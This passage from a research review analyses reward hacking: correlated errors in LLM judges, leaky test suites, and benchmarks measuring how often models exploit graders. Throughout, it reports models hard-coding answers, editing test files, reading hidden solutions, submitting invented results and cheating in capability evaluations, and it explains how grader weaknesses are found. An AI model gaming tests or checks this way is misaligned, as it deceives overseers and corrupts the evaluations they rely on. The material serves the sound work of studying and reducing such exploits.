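In the twenty-skill illustration, the policy is less likely to beat the grader on at least one skill when their residuals are correlated. This makes a grader that resembles the policy appear safer, but such a grader is also more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy gets 20% of questions wrong and the grader would get 10% wrong if it answered them itself. If their errors are independent, the grader is wrong on 10% of the questions that the policy misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the grader is wrong on about 33% of those questions.

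Two models can be wrong about the same question and still disagree, in which case the judge might reject the policy's answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement between two models and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. If both models are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52%, of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

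Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to academic questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

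Across 130 models, errors became more alike as accuracy increased, even between models from different developers. Shared mistakes may therefore become more common as models improve. These results are correlations, and the similarity measure used only multiple-choice answers, so they do not show that making a judge less similar to a policy would improve the judge's grading.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrate more accurate ones. A judge without an answer key can accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake, and reject a correct answer that it could not have found. If the policy is better than the judge at a skill, training against that judge may discourage correct answers as well as encourage wrong ones.

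A panel of judges helps only if their errors differ. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the panel above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In another set of ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors.

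Agreement among judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, they give the same scores as they would if the answer were really that good. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Even using a different kind of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and judges built specifically for marking decisions make correlated errors, but could not separate possible causes such as similar training and overly literal reading of the criteria.

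Optimisation can also make the overlap worse. When Zhou gave the self-trained model's answers to other judges, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong ones, up from 48% before training, and a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 77%, up from 57%. A panel of judges from three model families, which had to approve an answer unanimously, accepted 55%, up from 44%. The policy had trained only against its own judgments, so it had found errors that other models, including larger ones, were also likely to accept.

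### Test suites have no general level

The gap formula does not apply to a fixed test suite, where exploitation depends on which wrong programs pass and how likely the policy is to write one.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this using short Python tasks with about three original tests each and about 105 additional tests each from an extended collection. Zhang trained small models with either the original tests or the additional ones as the grader. Before training, Zhang sampled solutions to each task and measured how often they passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Across tasks, this frequency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the wrong rewards the policy later received.

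The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the models trained with them scored 0.20 points lower than those trained with the additional tests, a difference consistent with zero. The proportion of wrongly rewarded programs levelled off almost immediately. Zhang interprets this as selection of mistakes the models already made rather than learned exploitation. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so more capable models or longer training could give a different result.

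A gap in a test suite usually affects one task, and the same wrong program passes every time. A program that exploits missing leap-year tests earns no reward on a sorting task. A flaw in a judge can apply to many questions, as the meaningless patterns did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, so one learned habit can earn rewards across a whole training set. A judge's error rate can also change as the policy's answers change, so an audit before training is less informative.

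Fixed graders can err in different directions. Test suites tend to accept wrong programs, while rule-based checkers for mathematics more often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

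Deliberate search can still find gaps in a test suite that ordinary mistakes don't expose. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that looked for wrong repairs to real software that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could try repeatedly. Developers can ask a language model to write more tests, but in the same study 61.9% of the model-written tests rejected the correct repair. Model-written tests also depend on how well the model anticipates unusual cases, so a policy that anticipates them better may find cases the tests do not cover.

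## Do generally stronger models exploit graders more or less often?

If exploitation followed the general factor, a single capability score would predict which models exploit their graders most often. Several benchmarks now compare exploit rates with capability. Stronger models exploit graders less often on some benchmarks and more often on others.

None of these benchmarks calculates a general factor. Each uses a rougher measure of capability, such as one test of academic knowledge or the models' success on the same tasks that contain the exploits.

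### Benchmarks on which stronger models exploit less

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. *SpecBench* measured exploitation as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

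The gap between visible and hidden pass rates shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, but it remained even for the strongest models. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap varied mostly with the hidden pass rate. The trend therefore mostly shows that models with higher MMLU scores write programs that pass more hidden tests, as we would expect if there is a general factor.

The gap also includes different kinds of failure. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of test inputs. Other programs had features that worked separately but could not share data. Both are grader exploits, whether deliberate or not. But if stronger models make fewer honest mistakes, the gap will shrink even when they take deliberate shortcuts just as often.

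In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for more blatant exploits. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. An exploit meant writing the expected answers into the program, reading them from the test file or altering the tests. A language-model judge and a check for edited files flagged possible cases, which a person then reviewed.

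Ten models attempted the problems with the same tools, and their accuracy was the measure of capability. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the exploit rate fell as accuracy rose. Across all the models, the exploit rate showed no significant trend over time. A model can be highly capable without exploiting graders, since Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) with an exploit rate of zero.

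Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Exploit rates were much higher on these, especially for o4-mini and GPT-5. In a separate test with OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 1 of the 145 ordinary problems and 4 of the 9 ambiguous ones. The 95% interval for 4 out of 9 is 14% to 79%, so nine problems are too few to rank models reliably.

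The comparison also depends on how broadly an exploit is defined. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the ordinary problems. On another 20.7%, it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. GPT-5 did each on 0.7%. Counting heuristic solutions as exploits widens the gap between the models from 1.4 to 21.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weaker model, with 42% of its solutions legitimate and correct, against 77% for GPT-5. The broader definition therefore makes exploitation look much more like a weakness of less capable models.

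### Benchmarks on which stronger models exploit more

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified to contradict the written specification, so no honest solution could pass. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. Models had instructions to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty tests. Any program that passed was therefore an exploit, so the benchmark could identify exploits without a judge.

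Among the eight models tested, the more capable ones generally had higher exploit rates on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, passed 76% of the versions with a single altered value. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 exploited less often than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is consistent with the fall in exploit rates among Anthropic's models on EvilGenie.

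Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) report the clearest positive correlation between model strength and exploitation in *Chasing the Public Score*. They ran 13 models three times each on 34 machine-learning tasks. The agent's workspace contained the correct answers for a public test set, and a user kept demanding a higher public score for up to 30 rounds. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used those answers as a shortcut, for example by copying or training on them. Agents did this in 403 of the 1,326 runs.

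Chen and colleagues measured capability by how well each model ranked on private test data, whose answers the agent could not see. The rank correlation between capability and exploit rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. The correlation was highest after five rounds, so 0.72 is the fairer summary. Its 95% interval, based on 13 models, runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

The models also came from only four families. OpenAI's four models exploited the grader in 61% of their runs, Anthropic's five in 27%, and the Llama and DeepSeek models in about 4%. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in how developers train their models.

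*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested much newer agents on ten kinds of task. Most of the tasks contained a planted shortcut, such as a file with the coordinates of a photograph that the agent was supposed to locate from visual clues. For these tasks, the benchmark counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. The nine agents' average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

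Phan and colleagues compare these rates between two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three newer ones, but do not plot the rates against a capability score. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often after finding one. The comparison includes only two older models, and the newer ones differ from them in training as well as ability.

An agent's rate also varied from one kind of task to another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of the knowledge-work tasks but 2% of the board games. Excluding sycophancy, which is measured on a different scale, differences in agents' average rates explain about 48% of the variation between agents within each kind of task. The rest comes from chance and from how particular agents respond to particular kinds of task. So even a score that perfectly predicted an agent's average rate would leave about half of this variation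 unexplained.

### Both directions in one set of games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and automatically detected when models used them. In single-player games, the exploit was either a hidden file containing the solution or a bug in the rules, such as one that let a larger disk sit on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi. They report each model's exploit rate alongside its win rate in games where it did not use the exploit.

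The rank correlation between these two rates, calculated from the published figures for twelve models, is about 0.53 for hidden files and −0.42 for bugs. Averaged over all the exploits, including two that only appear in two-player games, the correlation is 0.22. Twelve models are too few to distinguish any of these values from zero. The opposite signs are still plausible, because a model has to search the file system to find a hidden solution, whereas Roth and colleagues note that a less capable model may trigger a bug by accident.

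### Why the direction changes

Greater ability can make exploitation more or less likely. A stronger model is better at finding exploits, but it is also better at solving tasks honestly, so it needs them less often.

Suppose a weak, a medium and a strong model find an exploit on 20%, 60% and 95% of tasks respectively. Each uses the exploit whenever it finds one and cannot solve the task honestly. If finding an exploit and solving the task honestly are independent, the exploit rate is the chance of finding an exploit multiplied by the chance of failing to solve the task honestly.

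| Tasks | Solved honestly (weak, medium, strong) | Weak model exploits | Medium model exploits | Strong model exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10%, 50%, 90% | 18% | 30% | 10% |
| Harder | 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 54% | 48% |
| Impossible | 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% | 60% | 95% |

All three models are equally inclined to exploit, yet the strong one exploits least on ordinary tasks and most on impossible ones. This could explain much of the disagreement between ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution exists, and the ordinary problems in EvilGenie, which stronger models can often solve. It also fits GPT-5's high exploit rate on the ambiguous problems, since some are practically impossible to pass without an exploit. Gabor and colleagues warn that exploitation may be moving to harder tasks than a fixed benchmark contains, rather than declining.

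The same reasoning helps explain two findings about difficulty that seem to conflict. Roth and colleagues made games harder to win, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models exploited more often. Zhong and colleagues gave models impossible tasks, and the models exploited less often when the original task was harder. The change to the games made honest success less likely but left the exploits as easy to find. The impossible tasks had no honest solution, so difficulty could only make them harder to exploit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need time to understand a complex program even to cheat. When Roth and colleagues made the exploits harder to find or use, exploit rates fell.

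A model's opportunities to exploit a grader also depend on the software that connects it to its tools. GPT-5's exploit rate was 2.9% on the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value and 76% on the SWE-bench ones. It could only submit programs on LiveCodeBench, but on SWE-bench it could run commands and edit files, including the tests. The tasks differed too, so the software may not explain the whole gap. Phan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 42% to 97%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

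Instructions can have an even larger effect. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on tasks with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to pass all the tests without modifying them, and the strictest told it to stop if it found a faulty one. GPT-5's exploit rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt, but the prompt didn't significantly affect performance on the original problems. Under the looser prompts, GPT-5 and the weaker o3 both exploited the tests more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest, o3 still exploited them 33% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.

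Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with four models and three tasks. All 12 runs were exploitative under the default prompt, but only one was when the prompt explicitly prohibited using the public answers. A capability score cannot predict this change, because each model is the same under both prompts.

### What the studies use as capability

The benchmarks also measure capability in different ways, which makes their correlations hard to compare.

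| Study | Measure of capability | What counts as an exploit | Exploitation as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | MMLU score | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Falls |
| Gabor and colleagues | Accuracy on the same problems | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | Falls among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Score on the original tasks | Passing an impossible task | Generally rises, but not among Claude models |
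| Chen and colleagues | Rank on private data for the same tasks | Using the public answers as a shortcut | Rises |
| Roth and colleagues | Win rate without exploits | Using a planted file or bug | Rises for files, falls for bugs |

Two models with the same MMLU score may differ greatly in their ability to build software, so a weak correlation between MMLU and exploitation could arise because MMLU measures the wrong ability. A broader score might still predict exploitation well.

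The other four studies measure performance on the same or closely related tasks, and that performance reflects both general ability and residual skill at those tasks. Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 could therefore mean that generally stronger models exploit graders more, or that models especially good at machine learning do.

Another problem with Roth and colleagues' win rate is that it leaves out games in which the model exploited. If a model mostly exploits when it is losing, the remaining games are the ones it found easier, and its win rate will look too high. This would push the correlation between win rate and exploit rate upwards.

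### When exploits change the capability score

Exploits can also distort the capability score. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, exploits the grader on 20 and honestly solves 40 of the other 80. Its score is 60% if the exploits count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. Discarding the 20 tasks gives 50%, which is correct only if the model would have solved half of them honestly. If those tasks were unusually hard and it would have solved only two of them, its true success rate is 42%.

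METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The table gives the time horizon for a 50% success rate under three ways of treating the cheating attempts.

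| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

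The choice also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring rule alone can create a correlation between such scores and exploit rates. Counting exploits as successes raises the scores of the models that exploit most, which pushes the correlation up. Counting them as failures pushes it down, at least if the models could have solved some of the exploited tasks without exploiting the grader.

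Private test data does not completely solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex exploited the grader in 97% and 91% of their runs, but had middling private ranks of 0.58 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these runs ended soon after reaching a perfect public score, before the agent had explored better methods. Exploitation therefore probably made these models look less capable than they were. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the correlation's decline from 0.77 to 0.72 to such cases.

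The same contamination can enter a score matrix. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, describes agents that find published solutions online or read the answers from files in the testing system, and calls cheating a primary confounder of benchmark scores. If a model exploits the graders of many benchmarks, its scores will rise together and look like general ability, whereas exploiting only one benchmark's grader will look like residual skill at that benchmark's tasks.

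### What comparisons across models can establish

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) do not infer a general effect of model scale from differences in exploit rates, because larger and smaller models also differ in training, prompting, architecture and the tasks they attempt. They also advise against combining different kinds of exploit into one rate, because altering a test file and neglecting an unmeasured quality have different causes.

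Ulurmak and Kurban also list what a study should report for its exploit rates to be interpretable:

- what it counts, such as attempts, runs or tasks
- whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code
- how many independent runs there were
- the rule for deciding what is an exploit
- whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole

Few comparisons vary only capability while holding all of these constant. Even the highest correlation here, 0.77, leaves about 40% of the variation in models' exploit ranks unexplained, and the relationship is weak or negative on other benchmarks. The general factor alone therefore probably predicts exploitation poorly, although a direct test would need a general score that excludes the exploited tasks. A weak correlation does not show that exploits come from residual skill, because differences in training, instructions, opportunities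 and graders could also produce it.

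## Do exploits come from leftover skill, inclination or faults in the grader?

A general score leaves out three things that affect how often a model exploits a grader. The model may be better or worse at finding exploits than its general level suggests, which is residual skill. It may be more or less willing to use them, which is propensity. And the grader itself may have many weaknesses or few. Roughly,

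exploit rate = O × F × U,

where O is the share of tasks on which the grader has a usable weakness, F is the chance that the model finds it, and U is the chance that the model uses a weakness it has found.

Suppose a grader has a weakness on half of its tasks. Model A finds 80% of the weaknesses and exploits 10% of those it finds, while model B finds 10% and exploits 80%. Both exploit the grader on 4% of tasks. If a user told both models to exploit the grader whenever they could, A's rate would rise to 40% and B's only to 5%. Repairing the grader would reduce both rates to zero.

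Most studies report only the overall exploit rate, which cannot distinguish between the possible causes. The causes also overlap, because a model inclined to exploit the grader will search harder for weaknesses and so find more of them.

### Similar success, different exploit rates

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tools and long tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs. The prompt did not mention exploits, and every task had an honest solution. The grader recomputed the answers where the models could not interfere, and a separate program checked the logs of their runs for exploits. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

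Success rate and exploit rate are almost uncorrelated across the 13 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.06, calculated from the published figures. For example, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% of tasks, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.5, but its exploit rate was 11.8%. The success rates all lie between 76% and 89%, though, so a relationship could still appear over a wider range of ability.

The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The intervals imply about 275 scored results per model, or about 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero.

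The benchmark also reports a large gap in each of its four families of tasks, but these figures are hard to interpret. V3's rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%, which cannot be simple percentages because a single exploit among a quarter of 275 results would already be about 1.5%.

The gap between the two models is probably due in part to inclination, but R1-Zero may also be better at finding exploits. In one run it read the checking program, worked out what the program failed to check, and submitted invented results, which takes some skill. Ulurmak and Kurban call the comparison only suggestive because the models also differ in their entire later training. Reinforcement learning does not always produce a high exploit rate. The Claude 4.5 models do not have one, although their developers used reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training process.

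Harder versions of the tasks kept the same exploits but made honest work more difficult, for example with more data or less time. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Part of the rise is probably because models are more willing to exploit when the honest route is long. Longer tasks also give a model more time to come across an exploit, so F may have risen too.

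### Changing only the instructions

Researchers can hold ability fixed by giving the same model the same tasks with different instructions. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did this with five models and 89 programming and system administration tasks. They placed each task's solution and tests in a directory with a notice about its contents, and automatically recorded whether the model opened them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did.

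| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 45% | 23% | 31% | 48% |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 16% | 25% | 12% | 17% | 60% |
| Avoid any information leak | 6% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 52% |
| Do not open solutions or tests | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Do not read this directory | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The last instruction names the directory, which makes the exploit easier to find. Three models still completely stopped using the exploit, so their low rates under that instruction must come from unwillingness rather than a lack of skill. Gemini's increase under the first warning could be chance, because the 12-point gap is only 1.6 times its standard error.

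The rates without an instruction are harder to interpret, because a model may not realise that the files are off limits. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts that run the same as one in which a model copies the solution without saying so.

Instructions had much less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Models exploited the shortcuts in more than half of the runs, and warning them against strategies that would not generalise lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Some of the shortcuts were overlaps in the data, such as near-duplicate records. A model can benefit from these without noticing, in which case an instruction can't stop it. Some of the exploits may be honest mistakes, like some of the failures that Zhao and colleagues counted in SpecBench.

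Inclination may not be a single trait either. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues. Each model exploited 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie problems. GLM-5.2 had the highest exploit rate of the four on the terminal tasks but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

Models also differ in the kind of exploit they use. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents improved other models and could see those models' scores. Of the 24 recorded exploits by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data from test questions. The GPT models rarely did this, and in three of their four exploits they repeated a procedure with different random seeds and kept the best score. A grader that blocks only one of these methods would make the models that use it look much more honest than the others.

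### How training instils the behaviour

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) presents a small environment for studying how models learn to exploit. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its answer file and the test file. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward whenever the tests pass. A separate check, which does not affect training, determines whether the model solved the original problem. An output that passes the tests but fails this check is an exploit.

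Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the tests. They then tried again with models that had not, this time fine-tuning them on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the tests, including those in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2% of the total. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the tests on 96% of problems, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

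A control experiment shows that the cheating examples caused the change in Qwen2.5-7B. With those examples removed and the reinforcement learning unchanged, the model's exploit rate stayed near zero. It solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other condition.

The proportion of exploits in the training data also mattered. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Models trained on a higher proportion generally began exploiting earlier, though Llama 3.2 3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% at all three levels. At 5%, it had seen only 100 exploits, fewer than the roughly 190 in the original data, but they made up a larger share of its training data.

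Changing a test file takes little skill, so these results mainly measure how often a model tries it. But the examples also taught a method. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the tests, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only by reinforcement learning always changed the problem to one it could solve. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, training needs some early attempts to reinforce, and a few examples can supply them.

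The behaviour also spread to HumanEval, which was not used in training. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to identify solutions that hard-coded the visible test answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as hard-coded rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a Qwen model specialised in coding. This exploit differed from the one in the training environment, which suggests that the models had learned a more general tendency to satisfy tests by any available means.

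Khalifa and colleagues count only solutions that pass the visible tests to keep differences in programming ability from distorting the exploit rate, but this works only partly. If a model produces 5 exploits and 95 honest solutions that pass, its rate is 5%. If training damages its programming so that it produces the same 5 exploits but only 45 passing honest solutions, the rate rises to 10%. Honest solutions would have to fall by about 94% to raise the rate from 4% to 41% in this way, so lost ability is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

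Training can also weaken the tendency to exploit graders. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for exploits during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measures inclination without counting exploits, by changing what a model believes its grader prefers and checking whether the model's behaviour follows. Two models that had learned to exploit coding tests followed the grader's supposed preferences much more than their unmodified versions did. This supports the idea that such training can produce a broad interest in pleasing the grader, although both were experimental models that researchers had trained to exploit.

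### Finding an exploit, or looking for one

To test whether exploits depend on skill, an experiment should make the exploit harder to find while keeping the reward for using it the same. Roth and colleagues did this with the word game Wordle. They hid the answer in a file at six levels of difficulty and ran five models 30 times at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next level, the file was in the model's starting directory among unrelated files. At the hardest, it was encrypted and deep in a crowded set of directories, with the key stored elsewhere.

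Exploit rates fell most sharply for Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, which read the answer in every run at the easiest level and never at the other levels.

Lack of ability is a poor explanation for such an abrupt drop. At the second level, a single command to list the files would have revealed the answer. In the main benchmark, where the solution was one directory deeper, Qwen3.6-plus found and read it in 12% of runs across eleven games, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 1.8%, or one run in 55. Both models could therefore reach a file that was harder to find than the one they did not read in Wordle.

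The models may not have looked for the file. When the prompt gives a file's location, a model may take this as permission to open it, in which case the 100% rate overstates willingness to cheat. A better test would tell the models at every level to find the answer by any means. If their rates still fell from the first level to the second, lack of skill would be the likely cause.

Skill probably matters more at the harder levels, because decrypting a file takes several correct steps. But the experiment records only whether a model read the answer, so a model that searches and fails gets the same result as one that never searches.

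Other results from the same environments show that discovery can limit exploitation. In series of ten Wordle games, three models often played several games before finding the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A high U and a low F would produce this pattern. However, the comparison is somewhat misleading, because repeat use can only be measured in runs where the model had already shown it was willing to cheat.

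Models also need skill to benefit from an exploit. Reading the hidden solution consistently helped them win, but planted bugs in the game rules helped only in some games. Sometimes a model triggered the bug without seeming to understand how to win with it. A policy in training would get no reward for such an attempt, so exploit rates that count attempts can overstate the skill that training would reinforce.

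*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates understanding from use more directly by measuring both how well models can explain their grader when asked and how often they exploit it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest understanding score of the models compared, 0.82, but its exploit rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models. The paper suggests that safety training partly suppressed the model's use of this understanding. The comparison includes too few models to estimate how often better understanding occurs alongside less exploitation.

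None of these experiments identifies residual skill in the statistical sense, because none removes the general factor first. They show only that models differ in the exploits they find and use.

### Weaknesses in the grader

A change to the grader can greatly affect how often the same policies exploit it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* repeated its tasks with stricter checks and less access to files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, agents exploited the grader in most runs on one benchmark but in no runs on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

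Weaknesses in tasks and their checks can also change apparent trends between model generations. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that exploit rates generally rose across successive model releases on five agentic benchmarks. The paper does not treat these rates as a fixed property of a model, because they depend on the weaknesses in each task and its checks.

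A grader that is itself a model has its own strengths and weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models with a benchmark called RewardHackBench. Each question had a good answer and a flawed one, and the benchmark measured how often a reward model scored the good answer higher. The 13 kinds of flaw included unsupported claims of authority, missing steps in an argument and missing caveats. In the professional questions, mostly about law and compliance, the two answers were almost the same length, so a reward model could not use length to tell them apart.

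Overall, the reward models preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The rate was below 50% in 10 of the 104 combinations of reward model and flaw, though most of these were close enough to 50% to be chance. The clearest exception was a 3-billion-parameter reward model that preferred the good answer in only 21% of cases where the other answer lacked necessary caveats.

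A grader that could not detect a flaw would choose at random and be right about 50% of the time. A score of 21% means that the grader favors something about the flawed answers, perhaps their greater confidence. Greater general ability might not remove this bias.

Larger reward models did somewhat better on average, but not reliably. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between size and overall score, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.63. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, below a model with 3 billion (82.8%) and one with 8 billion (84.1%). Another model with 8 billion scored only 71.8%. Liu and colleagues say the largest model did worse on most kinds of flaw than the 3-billion model and the better 8-billion model, but their results show it ahead on six kinds, behind on five and tied on two against each. The largest model also scored ten points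 higher overall than a much smaller model from its own family.

The reward models had different weak points. The one with the best overall score detected 96% of one kind of off-topic answer but only 61% of one kind of false authority. RM-Mistral, a model of similar size, detected 51% and 86%. A policy that drifts off topic would therefore gain more from RM-Mistral than from the top scorer, and the reverse is true for a policy that invents authority. In the gap formula, these differences are part of the grader's residual, so a grader's fault and a policy's relative skill can be two descriptions of the same thing.

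HARVE is a method for correcting such faults without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, **h**, then calculates the score as **w** · **h**, where **w** is a fixed list of weights. Liu and colleagues take pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher and average the difference between the two answers' **h**, which gives a direction associated with that flaw. They then take the part of **w** that lies along these directions, multiply it by α, and subtract the result from **w**.

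For example, let **w** be (3, 4), and suppose the model represents a good answer as (1, 2) and a flawed one as (3, 1). The good answer scores 11 and the flawed one 13. The flawed answer's list minus the good one's is (2, −1), and the part of **w** along this difference is (0.8, −0.4). Subtracting that part once (α = 1) changes the weights to (2.2, 4.4), and both answers score 11. With α = 1.25, the weights become (2, 4.5), and the good answer scores 11 and the flawed one 10.5.

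Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited reward models penalise the features that had skewed their scores. On the targeted kinds of flaw, the models preferred the good answer 21 percentage points more often on average. On other kinds of flaw, results improved for five models and fell by less than two points for three.

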